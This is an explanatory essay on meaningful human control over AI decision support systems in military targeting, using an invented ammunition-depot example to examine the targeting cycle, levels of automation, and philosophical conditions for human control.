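# Meaningful human control over military decisions supported by AI

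## How a military attack is decided and where AI enters

Meaningful human control is the requirement that people have enough knowledge, time and power for a use of force to be their decision. The phrase comes up in a long debate about autonomous weapon systems, which, once a person has activated them, select and attack targets without further human intervention. Most participants accept that people should keep some control over such weapons. Ekelhof (2018) pointed out in *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* that they disagree about what control means and what people should control: the weapon, some of its functions, or each attack.

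Armed forces have also adopted a different kind of AI, decision support systems, which gather, sort or rank information, or recommend an action, and leave the decision to a person. Ukraine has one called Delta, Israel has the Gospel and Lavender, and the United States has the Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) describes all of these as tools that draw on many sources of intelligence to support military decisions, usually about targets. The United States opened an air and missile campaign against Iran on 28 February 2026. According to senior officials cited in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), the Pentagon relied on Maven during the campaign to identify its most important targets and to help choose the weapons.

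A person still approves the strike, but how meaningful that approval is depends on the work that other people, and now software, have already done on the target.

### The targeting cycle

Ekelhof, who sat in on targeting courses and exercises and talked with more than fifty practitioners, describes targeting as a cycle of decisions in which the bomb is dropped late. NATO doctrine divides the cycle into six phases, though in practice they overlap and staffs move back and forth between them. In an invented example, the possible target is a long warehouse beside a railway siding at the edge of a town, where the enemy may be storing artillery shells.

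Before anyone looks at the warehouse, representatives of NATO's member states, sitting as the North Atlantic Council, decide that military intervention is necessary, set its aims (often vaguely) and approve broad sets of targets. Military supplies and storage facilities are a typical set. In phase one, the joint force commander, who runs the campaign, turns these political aims into military objectives, and the staff turn those into tasks. For example, the objective might be to weaken the enemy's artillery, and one of the tasks might be to cut off its supply of shells.

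The warehouse becomes a target in phase two, which takes most of the time and people. Intelligence analysts work out how shells travel from factory to gun, because the value of one depot depends on the rest of the supply system. This can take months. Imagery specialists study satellite and drone pictures for trucks, guard posts and loading gear. Targeteers, the staff who specialise in this process, assemble the results into a file. The next step is vetting, a check that the intelligence is correct and that the building is used for the purpose stated in the file. A building's use can change. According to a preliminary US military assessment that Klare describes, intelligence maps did not show that a former military site at Minab, in Iran, had been converted into the school that a US missile hit in February 2026.

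Validation is a separate check of whether destroying the depot serves the commander's objectives and is lawful, whether the site is politically or culturally sensitive, and what happens if nobody attacks it. If the answers are satisfactory, one of the force's components (air, land, sea or special operations) nominates the depot for the joint target list. Staff review it again in a working group, and it then goes before a board where legal, political and other advisers sit with the commander. After hearing their advice, the commander approves the target, rejects it, or suspends it, for instance because the intelligence is insufficient.

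In phase three, specialists choose the means of attack, a task known as weaponeering, and estimate the harm to civilians nearby. Ekelhof stresses that the commander receives an estimate, not a certainty. In phase four, the commander gives final approval and assigns the depot to a unit. Phase five repeats much of the earlier planning in finer detail and ends with the attack, which follows its own short sequence: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. This is the first phase in which anyone releases a weapon. In phase six, analysts assess the result. They can usually see whether the depot's roof has fallen in, but it is harder to establish whether the enemy's guns now fire less. The answer feeds back into phase one.

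Ekelhof cites an estimate that intelligence personnel perform 85 to 90 percent of targeting. So by the time the commander considers the depot, other people have determined most of what the commander will know about it.

The depot is a deliberate target, one that planners know about early enough to put through the full process. A convoy of trucks that pulls out of the siding at dusk is a dynamic target, because nobody planned for it and it will soon be gone. (American doctrine called the two kinds "planned" and "immediate" until the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* replaced the terms.) According to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, the US process for planning air attacks on deliberate targets takes 72 hours from guidance to execution, a timetable that dates from the Vietnam War. A separate process handles dynamic targets faster, but only a few of them, because commanders keep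 few aircraft on alert.

### The three legal rules

Three rules of the law of war govern an attack. Distinction means forces may attack only military targets, so they may attack the warehouse if it serves the enemy's forces but not if it holds the town's grain. Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm the commander expects would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Precautions are the feasible steps an attacker must take to verify the target and spare civilians. At the depot, these might be another look at the siding, a smaller bomb, or an attack when the road is empty.

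Proportionality in particular requires the commander to compare two forecasts, the harm an attack is expected to cause and the military advantage it is expected to bring. Both come largely from the file and the damage estimate, so a mistake in either can distort the legal judgement even when the commander weighs them carefully.

An attack can also be lawful but unwise. According to a 2026 commentary in War on the Rocks, British doctrine has a legal adviser consider whether forces could strike within international law and a policy adviser consider whether they should. In the commentary's example, a force could lawfully kill an enemy commander who is exploring a ceasefire through a back channel, but the strike would almost certainly end the talks. No fixed rule settles whether to strike in such a case, and calculating the blast radius is of little help.

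### What the AI tools do

Militaries used software in this process long before the present wave of AI. Programs that calculate a weapon's effect and estimate collateral damage were already in use when Ekelhof wrote. These programs follow fixed rules and give the same output for the same input. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) explains that newer systems extract statistical patterns from large datasets, and that how they get from input to output is often hard to follow. The paper groups the tools by whether they describe what is there, make a prediction, or recommend a course of action. Many products do all three.

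Recognising objects in images is the oldest use of military AI in this process, and it belongs mostly to phase two and to the search for dynamic targets. Human analysts cannot keep up with the volume of images. A technology chief at the satellite company Maxar estimated in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of the company's images, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. At the depot, a computer-vision model would mark and count the trucks in each new picture. It would not establish what they carry, because trucks full of flour look much like trucks full of shells. A person or another program would still have to infer from "eleven trucks" that the site is an ammunition depot.

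Tools for combining data put radar tracks, intercepted communications, images and written reports on one map, so that an analyst can see, for example, that trucks arrived at a siding an hour after a phone call mentioned it. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed the Pentagon's Maven project, has said that analysts used to spend about 97 percent of their time gathering such material and 3 percent analysing it.

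Scoring tools estimate what a person or a building is. The US National Security Agency's Skynet program processed records of calls and movements from Pakistan's mobile phone network and gave each person a score, high for a suspected courier of a terrorist organisation and low for a civilian. Nadibaidze and colleagues note that the scores informed drone strikes, among other operations, though they were probably only one part of how the agency's users identified targets. Israel has used Lavender to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants and the Gospel to propose buildings as targets. An analyst can check the label on a truck against its picture, but no picture shows that a person is a courier. Checking a score therefore means going back to other intelligence about the person, which takes time.

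In phases three and four, pairing tools match targets with weapons and the units that could deliver them. For the depot, such a tool might rank two aircraft and a missile battery by how soon each could strike.

Language models, the technology behind chatbots, can be used in any phase, since every phase produces documents. They summarise reports, answer questions about the data in ordinary language and draft plans and orders. Palantir's demonstrations show how far this might go. In a 2023 pitch video described by VICE, an operator uses a chatbot to send a drone on reconnaissance, generate several plans of attack and organise the jamming of enemy communications. NDTV, drawing on reporting by *Wired*, describes a demonstration in which the software alerts an analyst to unusual enemy activity and the analyst then questions the chatbot about it. These demonstrations are sales material with invented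 scenarios, and CSIS notes that the 2023 one showed planned features. They are therefore better evidence of what Palantir intends than of what military headquarters actually do.

### What a Maven user sees and clicks

Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon effort to label objects in drone footage. It grew into the Maven Smart System, a platform for intelligence, targeting and command. In March 2026 the deputy secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered that the system become a program of record, which gives it stable long-term funding, according to Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026), which drew on Reuters reporting. CSIS estimates that the system has roughly 80,000 users, but that figure is extrapolated from 20,000 in May 2025 and relies on Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months.

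The user looks at a map, which drew on 179 data sources in the version that US Central Command ran in 2024. When a computer-vision model finds something in a live satellite or drone feed, a yellow box appears around it. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study of the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, the unit that did the most to develop the system for artillery, found that what else the user sees depends on role and security clearance. An analyst and a commander can therefore see different information about the same depot.

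The Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment*, written by a targeting officer in that corps around mid-2023, describes the next steps. Analysts accept or reject the detections in an image, which also helps improve the model. They then vet and validate the remaining detections against documents the commander has already approved: a list of the most valuable kinds of target, standards for selecting them, and a table of guidance for attacking them. Detections that pass go to a page called Target Workbench, where staff prioritize them and send them to the system that directs the guns.

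The user chooses the weapon on the same platform. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, the user selects a detected target, and the software proposes and ranks aircraft or other means of attack. The user compares the options by time to strike, distance and fuel, picks one, orders the strike and watches the result on a live feed. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that the same work used to take eight or nine separate systems, with people moving detections from one to the next by hand.

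The platform also uses language models. Anthropic's Claude was added in late 2024, although the Pentagon has turned to other suppliers after a dispute with the company. Klare writes that commanders can ask the combined system for lists of targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, ranked by strategic importance, and that after an attack it can review the damage reports and produce new lists within minutes.

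According to Probasco, the 18th Airborne Corps used about 20 people in its exercises to match the output of the best-regarded American targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war, which had more than 2,000. Results from exercises may not hold in war, and the comparison measures only efficiency, but it suggests how many people who once handled a target file may no longer do so. The officer's account also suggests that much of the commander's judgement goes into criteria signed earlier, which analysts then use to test each detection. Approving a particular truck or depot becomes a matter of applying those criteria. Armies used such criteria before AI, but speed makes them more important. Criteria written for dozens of targets a day may fit badly when the software finds thousands, and the person who wrote them may never see the cases that fit worst.

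### The strike, the campaign and the war

Attacking the depot involves decisions at three levels. Someone decides to hit this warehouse tonight, someone has already decided that the campaign will target artillery ammunition rather than, say, bridges, and a government or alliance has decided to use force at all. These correspond only roughly to what officers call the tactical, operational and strategic levels, because strategy covers much more than the choice to go to war.

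AI is most visible in individual strikes. At the campaign level, American planners' main product for air power is a daily order that assigns every mission over 24 hours. It routinely covers hundreds of targets, each with its own aircraft, crew, weapons and refuelling. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco found that planners have coordinated much of the target list in spreadsheets and slides that are hard to keep consistent. They propose that AI assemble the data, schedule the aircraft and draft the orders, but they found no existing Air Force tool that manages the whole cycle. For the decision to use force, AI could be used for early warning, simulations and predictions of how an adversary would respond. Nadibaidze and colleagues found few details of any real use at this strategic level up to September 2024.

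People at each level mostly accept the decisions made at the level above. A legal adviser reviewing a strike on an ammunition depot does not reconsider the decision to target ammunition rather than bridges, and the air crew does not reconsider the decision to go to war. So staff could review every target carefully even though nobody had checked the ranking used to select those targets for review. Information also travels upwards, as analysts' reports on depots and convoys become part of what a government believes about the enemy.

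### In, on and out of the loop

The human role is usually described by its position relative to a "loop", the cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. A person is in the loop if the system needs that person's approval for each action. A person is on the loop if the system acts by itself while the person watches and can stop it. A person is out of the loop if nobody can intervene in time.

Since the 1980s, operators of the American air defence systems Patriot and Aegis have been able to switch on a mode in which the system engages incoming missiles and aircraft automatically. An operator using this mode is on the loop when there is time to halt an engagement, but out of the loop when a missile arrives too fast for that, so the same operator can move between the two positions from one attack to the next.

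Maven's makers and users say it keeps people in the loop. According to Newsmax, Palantir says that its software does not make lethal decisions and that humans remain responsible for selecting and approving targets. In the depot example, several people would be in the loop, each controlling part of the process: the analyst who accepted the detection, the targeteer who moved the file forward, the lawyer who raised no objection, and the commander who approved the attack. Nadibaidze and colleagues caution that having a person in or on the loop does not guarantee the quality of that person's involvement. The definitions of these terms support this point, because they specify who must act and when, but not what that person knows. A commander who has spent a week with the file on the depot and one who has seen only a yellow box and a recommended bomb are both in the loop.

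## What separates an automated decision from a supported one

The commander who spent a week with the depot's file and the commander who saw only a yellow box both used decision support systems. These systems are not a formal topic in the long-running UN talks on autonomous weapons because people, in theory, still make the targeting decision, as Nadibaidze explains in *Do AI Decision Support Systems ‘Support’ Humans in Military Decision-Making*. Whether the talks cover a system therefore depends on whether it counts as decision support or as an autonomous weapon, which is harder to determine than the definitions suggest.

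### The definitions

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, considers a weapon autonomous if, once activated, it selects targets and uses force on them without human involvement. According to Outlook India's summary of the ICRC's account, the weapon's sensors detect characteristics such as heat, shape or speed, and its software compares them with a target profile that people set beforehand. The person who activates the weapon may not know which object it will hit, or when.

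The US Department of Defense uses almost the same definition in the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons. It counts a weapon as autonomous even if an operator supervises it and can override it. The directive separately defines semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A missile that steers itself onto a tank is semi-autonomous if a gunner selected the tank. This distinction leaves open what counts as selecting a target.

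A decision support system, by contrast, leaves the decision to a person. Klaudia Klonowska, a researcher in international law at the Asser Institute, has proposed identifying these systems by whether their software connects directly to a weapon. *Decision-Support Systems and Human-Machine Interaction* (Woodcock, 2023) reports her argument at a panel in The Hague that some software can pass its result directly to a weapon, whether or not a person stands in between, while a decision support system needs a person to turn its output into action. Her test is stricter than the ICRC's definition, under which a missile battery that waits for its operator's approval is not autonomous. Klonowska would still class the battery's software as a decision-making system, because it is linked to the launcher and someone could remove the approval step.

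### SIPRI's comparison

Blanchard and Bruun (2025) compared autonomous weapons with decision support systems in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, written for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). They argue that the main difference is whether the user decides on the particular target. The user of an autonomous weapon decides in general terms, for example to attack radars of a certain type in a certain area, and the weapon applies that decision to whatever radar it finds. With a decision support system, the user decides on the particular radar. Autonomous weapons do not require AI, and some people classify landmines as autonomous weapons.

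Autonomous weapons operate only in the stage of the targeting cycle when forces carry out the attack, whereas decision support systems can contribute at any stage. For example, a tool that ranks possible targets affects which ones staff look at in the first place.

An autonomous weapon that mistakes a bus for a troop carrier will attack the bus unless something prevents it, but when a decision support system makes the same mistake, someone has to believe it and act on it before anyone gets hurt. Safeguards for autonomous weapons have therefore concentrated on limiting the target types, area and duration in advance, and on ways to stop the weapon. Blanchard and Bruun argue that the important question for decision support systems is whether users can challenge, correct or disregard the output.

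The legal assessment also happens at different times. The user of an autonomous weapon assesses distinction and proportionality before switching it on, and that assessment can become outdated as civilians move into the area. The user of a decision support system can make the assessment closer to the attack but bases it partly on the software's output, and the law is unsettled on how far users may rely on that output.

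Blanchard and Bruun think the difference can disappear in practice. Operators working at speed have less time to check the software's output, and automation bias inclines them to accept it with too little checking. At worst, they write, armed forces use decision support systems as "de facto" autonomous weapons, with an operator who passively approves what the software recommends. They conclude that whether a system counts as decision support or an autonomous weapon can depend more on its configuration, the rules of engagement and the chain of command than on the software itself. They worked from published literature and consultations with experts, so their comparison explains how a support tool could become an autonomous weapon in practice but does not measure how often that has happened.

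### A scale with ten levels

Engineers have long used a finer scale than these two categories. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, 1978), a study of remotely operated underwater machines, set out ten levels of automation. The table uses the common later wording of the scale and applies it to choosing an aircraft to bomb the depot.

| Level | What the computer does | At the depot |
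|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | Staff choose the aircraft by hand |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | Lists every aircraft in range |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Shows the three that could strike tonight |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Recommends one aircraft |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Sends the order when the commander clicks |
| 6 | Allows limited time for a veto, then acts | Sends the order after 30 seconds unless the commander stops it |
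| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Sends the order and notifies the commander |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | Sends the order and keeps a log |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its program calls for it | Sends the order and reports only certain cases |
| 10 | Acts without regard to the person | Sends the order, with no report and no way to stop it |

The usual boundary between support and automation lies between levels 5 and 6. If the commander does nothing, the strike goes ahead at level 6 but not at level 5. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations of Maven, the software ranks several aircraft and the user picks one and orders the strike, which puts the choice of aircraft at about level 3.

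Giving a whole strike a single number can mislead, because a strike involves many tasks. *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) applied the scale separately to gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Software might discard thousands of satellite images that no person ever sees, which is close to level 10, while a pilot carries out the resulting strike entirely by hand. Gregor Pavlin, a scientist at the defence company Thales, told the panel Woodcock reported on that automating the early stages is safer, because people further along can catch a wrong detection, while fewer people are left to catch a mistake by a machine that selects actions. That seems right for false alarms, but less so for what the software leaves out, since people further along have no way of seeing it.

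Like the terms in, on and out of the loop, the scale does not register what the person knows.

### Hard cases

Blanchard and Bruun use the Patriot air defence system as their example of a machine that changes category when its crew switches it from manual to "auto-fire" mode. A crew that switches to auto-fire has still made a general decision to shoot down whatever approaches in a certain way. The quality of that decision depends on the surroundings. Automatic air defences can react faster than a human operator, according to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, but auto-fire is far more dangerous near a civilian flight path than in open sea, where few things other than a missile behave like one. So a decision can be automated and still be under reasonable human control if the crew knows what is likely to come within range.

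On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone struck a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. According to Outlook India's account of a *New York Times* investigation, human operators directed the drone towards the station, and onboard software then chose the object to hit, probably the propane tanks. The wreckage contained an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer suited to running AI models, and software that appeared to use visual recognition. Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and forensic investigators made this assessment, which Russia has not publicly confirmed.

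If the assessment is right, someone chose to attack a petrol station, and that choice created most of the danger to civilians. The software chose to hit the tanks rather than, for example, the roof or a parked truck, which may have made the explosion worse. The US directive could be applied either way, depending on whether the target was the station, which the operators selected, or the tanks, which the drone selected. On the first reading, the drone was a guided weapon with unusually capable final guidance. The larger the area operators send such a drone to, the harder it is to argue that they selected the target. If they had sent it to the eastern suburbs with a profile for fuel storage, the software would have chosen this station and therefore who was harmed.

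Ukraine's interceptor drones are an easier case because a person selects the specific target, even though the interceptor does most of the flying. According to the country's defence ministry, the operator picks an incoming drone and gives the order to engage, and the interceptor can then complete the attack by itself.

Suppose software ranks possible ammunition depots and a commander approves the top forty together, but entry 31 is a flour store. If an analyst examined every entry before the commander received the list, a person misjudged the flour store. If nobody examined the entries, the commander decided to attack the forty highest-scoring sites, and the software determined that the flour store was one of them. The commander still made a real decision, possibly an important one for the campaign, but did not decide whether to attack that particular building.

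American targeting doctrine may be moving towards level 6, where a person has only a short time to veto an action. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes an April 2026 revision with a new chapter on the future. The chapter envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", whereas humans initiate them under current practice. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The value of the monitoring would depend partly on how long the person has. A veto lasting a few seconds gives control over errors visible on the screen, but almost none over errors in the intelligence behind the target. Someone watching live video could notice a bus driving into view and press stop, which may save lives, but could not find out that the intelligence on the building is two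 years old.

The British armed forces are building the Digital Targeting Web, a network to connect sensors, headquarters and weapons. According to POST, its first elements are due in 2026. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported in November 2026 that slides on the project carried the phrase "autonomous by default, human by exception". Taken literally, the phrase would put the web at level 6 or higher, but it does not specify which tasks are autonomous by default. The web is an autonomous weapon system if those tasks include attacks, and a heavily automated decision support system if they are limited to tasks such as passing data between headquarters or sending a drone for a second look.

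The UK Ministry of Defence's *Digital Targeting Web Challenge Book 2026* (2026), a guide for companies that might build parts of the targeting web, does not resolve what separates an automated decision from a supported one. One of its principles is "Assume automation; prove trust". The ministry wants software that identifies targets automatically and presents them to users, and in one scenario human operators validate the results. It also requires that humans remain in the loop, "augmenting decision making rather than taking the decisions". The ministry probably meant that AI should augment decisions and people should make them, but its wording reverses the roles.

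The UK Ministry of Defence says publicly that it does not intend to develop a fully autonomous weapon, and that weapons which identify, select and attack targets must have "context-appropriate human involvement", according to Computer Weekly's *UK MoD awards more than two dozen contracts for AI targeting systems*. Luke Pollard, a defence minister, has also told Parliament that people must remain responsible for decisions to use force, as UA.News' *Britain backs UN document on autonomous weapons development* reports. It is unclear how much human involvement these statements require when one program selects the targets and a separate weapon attacks them. In June, Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reported that British defence officials were considering lifting the requirement that humans always choose targets.

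### The argument that the line collapses

Cases like the unexamined list suggest a general argument against the distinction:

1. A decision belongs to whoever's judgement changes the outcome.
2. Some people who approve a machine's recommendations never change the outcome.
3. Therefore some decisions that count as supported are automated in effect.

Testimony from Gaza makes the claim about approvers plausible. One Israeli intelligence officer described spending about 20 seconds on a target that Lavender had proposed, and having "zero added value as a human" beyond giving a stamp of approval. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) takes the quotation from an investigation by +972 Magazine and Local Call. The Israeli military disputes the investigation's account, describing Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and stressing that an entry in it does not by itself make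 anyone a lawful target. The officer's statement does not establish how often approvers turned a target down, which is the relevant question here.

Even a complete record of approvals is not enough to tell an automated decision from a supported one. A commander might read 500 files closely enough to catch a bad recommendation and approve all 500 because they were sound. Someone who clicked through them without reading would leave the same record. A perfect approval rate is grounds for suspicion, but showing that the decisions were automated requires showing that the approver would have accepted almost anything the software recommended.

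It also matters who or what makes the decision if the approver does not. Commanders were signing their staffs' recommendations long before AI, and if intelligence personnel do most of the work of targeting, as an estimate cited by Ekelhof suggests, many commanders may have had little to add. Those decisions were still not automated, because someone on the staff had judged the warehouse. When software does the staff's work, the last person to exercise judgement may be whoever set the score above which a building counts as a depot. People have then made a general decision that a machine applies to particular buildings, which is how Blanchard and Bruun describe an autonomous weapon. The argument succeeds on this point, at least where nobody else examines the target.

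A person who approves targets can refuse them, which is a real difference from an autonomous weapon, where no one has a comparable chance to refuse after launch. If the day's list looks clearly unacceptable, the approver can stop the whole process. But to refuse the one bad target in a hundred, the approver needs some way of telling which one it is. Without that, the approver can refuse only by stopping everything or by rejecting targets at random, and an officer under orders is unlikely to do either.

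Blanchard and Bruun point out that responsibility for legal determinations rests with humans and cannot pass to a machine, so in law the approver did decide. But a person can be legally responsible for a strike without having made the judgement that led to it, just as a ship's captain may answer for a collision that happened while he was asleep. If anything, the legal duty makes approval without judgement harder to defend. Neil Davison of the ICRC told the panel in The Hague that software which recognises the shape of a tank provides only a technical proxy for a legal judgement. Someone still has to judge whether it is lawful to attack that tank at that moment, and an approver who merely accepts the detection has not done so.

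Defenders of the distinction can also say that some approvals are empty but don't have to be, because armed forces could train approvers and give them time. Klonowska observed that a user with five hours can work with a decision support system very differently from a user with one. Jurriaan van Diggelen, of the Dutch research organisation TNO, suggested that software could set out the pros and cons of several actions instead of presenting only the one it rates highest, which would make it easier for the user to be critical. Neither measure would help with an autonomous weapon after launch, because it has no approver. Probably the best reason to keep the two categories apart is that a decision support system has a place for human judgement, even when an armed force leaves no time for it. However, giving approvers more time would make targeting slower, and armed forces buy these systems largely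 for speed. The British ministry lists a shorter targeting process among its aims.

### Testing whose decision it was

The argument and the replies together suggest asking of any approval whether a different human judgement would have changed the outcome, and whether the person could have reached that judgement. Anyone with a working stop button can change the outcome, so the main difficulty is whether the person had the knowledge, time and authority to judge differently. In a similar account of human agency, Nadibaidze asks that people be able to understand and reasonably foresee a system's effects in context, and to decide and act on that understanding.

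Suppose the depot actually holds flour, not ammunition. Either commander could have prevented the strike by refusing. The commander with the file had months of pictures and analysts to question, and might well have discovered the mistake. The commander with the yellow box had no way to discover it, so the judgement that this was an ammunition depot was in effect automated. If the picture was live, the same commander could still have seen that the road outside was full of people, so that part of the decision remained human. One part of a decision can therefore be automated while another is not.

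The questions are easiest to ask after a mistake, when investigators know which judgement would have been right. To test approvals in general, an armed force could insert known errors into the queue during exercises and count how many its approvers catch.

Klonowska's main objection to the idea of human control is that it assumes a person who judges independently, when in practice nobody can separate the machine's influence from the person's. The objection applies here too, because the commander who spent a week with the file may have spent it reading material that software had filtered, ranked and summarised. Whether the commander could have reached a different judgement depends partly on whether the software kept the evidence for one. The commander's ability to do so will often be a matter of degree, and it will be greater if they could also consult a source the software had not processed.

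## What makes human control meaningful

The question of whether an approver could have judged differently grew out of a debate about weapons that attack without human approval. In 2012, the British campaign group Article 36 called for a ban on fully autonomous armed robots. Its *Killer Robots* (2013) then proposed that international law require meaningful human control over individual attacks. *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (Amoroso and Tamburrini, 2021) credits the group with putting human control at the centre of the debate.

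The word "meaningful" was meant to rule out control in name only. In a later briefing, Article 36 (2015) explained that control must be more than a person pressing a button in response to a computer prompt. Horowitz and Scharre's *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015), a primer for the Washington think tank CNAS, illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Peter Asaro. A person sits in a room and presses a button whenever a light bulb goes on. Each press fires a weapon, but the person knows nothing about any of the shots. An officer who approves a strike whenever a yellow box appears on the map has little more meaningful control.

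### The early lists of conditions

Between 2013 and 2016, campaigners and researchers published several lists of what control requires. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of experts who campaign on military robots, proposed a strict list at the UN talks in 2014. *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Roff and Moyes, 2016) gives the most detailed list. Richard Moyes, who runs Article 36, coined the phrase "meaningful human control".

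| List | What people must know | What they must do | Must someone be able to stop the attack? | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 36, 2013 | Adequate information on the target area, why an object has been suggested as a target, the mission's aims and the weapon's effects | Start the attack by a deliberate act | Not listed | Those who assess the information and carry out the attack answer for the outcome |
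| ICRAC, 2014 | Everything relevant about the target area, including changes since planning | Think actively about the attack, with enough time to deliberate | Yes, rapidly | None listed |
| Horowitz and Scharre, 2015 | Enough about the target, weapon and context to ensure the attack is lawful | Make an informed, conscious decision | No | Proper design and testing of the weapon, and trained operators |
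| Roff and Moyes, 2016 | Accurate information on the aim, the technology and the context | Act while the information is still relevant | Yes, though another machine may do it | Predictable, reliable and transparent technology; accountability |

Article 36's list already fits decision support in one respect, since it requires people planning an attack to know why an object has been suggested as a target. An approver who sees a score without the reasons for it does not know this.

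Horowitz and Scharre objected to ICRAC's list because armed forces have fought without perfect, live knowledge of the target area since at least the catapult, and a thrown rock cannot be recalled. A definition that rules out the sling cannot explain what is new about autonomous weapons. They based their own account on weapons already in use. A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range has seconds to decide and relies entirely on sensors and computers, but knows what the missile does and why the aircraft is a target. At least 30 countries have defensive systems that fire by themselves under human supervision. Horowitz and Scharre hold that the pilot and the supervising crews have meaningful control, whereas under ICRAC's list the pilot does not if the missile cannot be recalled.

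Their method assumes that familiar weapons are under adequate control, which is open to doubt. Their paper notes that American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq and killed the pilots. At the UN talks in April 2015, CNAS (2015) offered their list as a description of how people control existing weapons and left open whether states should adopt the concept of meaningful human control.

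Roff and Moyes went further, arguing that armed forces establish control not only during attacks but also before a war, through design and training, and after it, through accountability. They also held that a person must make a legal judgement about every attack, at the tactical level. Approving a campaign does not give a general control over the strikes in it. They inferred this from Article 57 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which places the duty of precaution on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". An autonomous weapon therefore may not move from one attack to the next unless a person orders it to.

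Some lawyers doubt that the concept adds anything to existing law. The Modern War Institute's *What Is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway?* observes that the law of war already requires commanders to gather information about the target and the weapon's effects. Horowitz and Scharre describe two schools of thought. One treats meaningful human control as a principle for designing and using weapons so that people can obey existing law. The other treats it as an additional rule, and holds that a weapon that fails it should be illegal even if it could satisfy every existing rule. Roff and Moyes reply to the legal critics that complying with the law is not enough when its key terms can be interpreted broadly. If armed forces come to call a week of strikes across a province one "attack", a single legal judgement could cover all of them.

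### Tracking and tracing

The early lists name things that people need for control without explaining what control is. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven tried to supply a theory of it in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). According to the summary in Wood (2026), an article on autonomous systems and the human will, they built on guidance control, an older idea in the philosophy of responsibility. A person has guidance control over an action if the mechanism that produces it responds to reasons and is the person's own. For example, someone who would stop on learning of a good reason to stop has guidance control, unlike someone having a seizure.

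Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set two conditions for extending this idea to machines:

- **Tracking**: the system demonstrably responds to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances. These include plain facts that bear on what to do, such as whether an object is a tank.
- **Tracing**: the system's behaviour can be traced to at least one person with a proper moral understanding of it. That person understands what the system can do and what effects it may have, and also that other people may rightly hold them responsible for those effects.

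Neither condition requires a human in the loop, so in principle a weapon could satisfy both while choosing its own targets all day, which Roff and Moyes would forbid. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven did not think autonomous weapons would meet the conditions, because such weapons cannot follow the reasoning that international law requires and are too inflexible to adjust to everything morally relevant around them. The conditions can also rule out cases that a simple approval rule would allow. If an officer reads the entire file but would approve the strike whatever the file contained, the decision does not track the reasons in it.

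### Both conditions at the depot

Suppose software ranks a warehouse seventh among likely ammunition depots and recommends bombing it tonight. An analyst reviews the recommendation and a commander approves it. Because the software cannot bomb anything itself, the system to examine includes the people who act on its output.

To check tracking, list the facts that ought to affect the decision, change them one at a time, and see whether the outcome changes.

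The most important fact is what the warehouse holds. If it held flour instead of shells, the same trucks would come and go, and the score would be the same. The strike would be called off only if somebody consulted a source that could reveal the difference, such as a freight record or an informant. If the analyst does this routinely, the system as a whole tracks the contents of the warehouse, even though the software does not. Nothing in the system tracks them if the analyst only confirms that the boxes on the image contain trucks.

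Suppose that families fleeing the fighting have camped in the yard since yesterday. A model built to count trucks may have no category for tents. The commander can still see them if the picture is live and the commander looks at it.

The commander's aims can also change. If the force now wants the railway intact for its own supplies, depots beside the track should move down the list, but they will stay near the top until someone changes the weights in the ranking.

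Software can also respond to the wrong reasons. If its developers trained the ranking on targets that earlier officers approved, a high score means that the warehouse resembles what those officers approved, including their mistakes. The ranking would look responsive, and approvers would rarely disagree with it, but it would be tracking the earlier officers' habits. For the arrangement to be "demonstrably" responsive, an armed force has to test it with cases like the flour store.

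Tracing requires a person who understands both the system's weaknesses and their own responsibility for its use. The engineer who built the model knows that it confuses grain stores with ammunition stores, but has never heard of this town and does not expect to answer for bombing it. The commander expects to answer for the bombing, but believes that a score of 0.9 means a 90 percent chance of finding ammunition, when the score measures only how closely a site resembles earlier depots. Together they have the understanding that tracing requires, but neither has all of it. This is fairly easy to fix. If the engineer explains the weakness and the commander then forbids attacks based on the score alone, the commander has the necessary understanding, and every later decision made under that rule can be traced to it.

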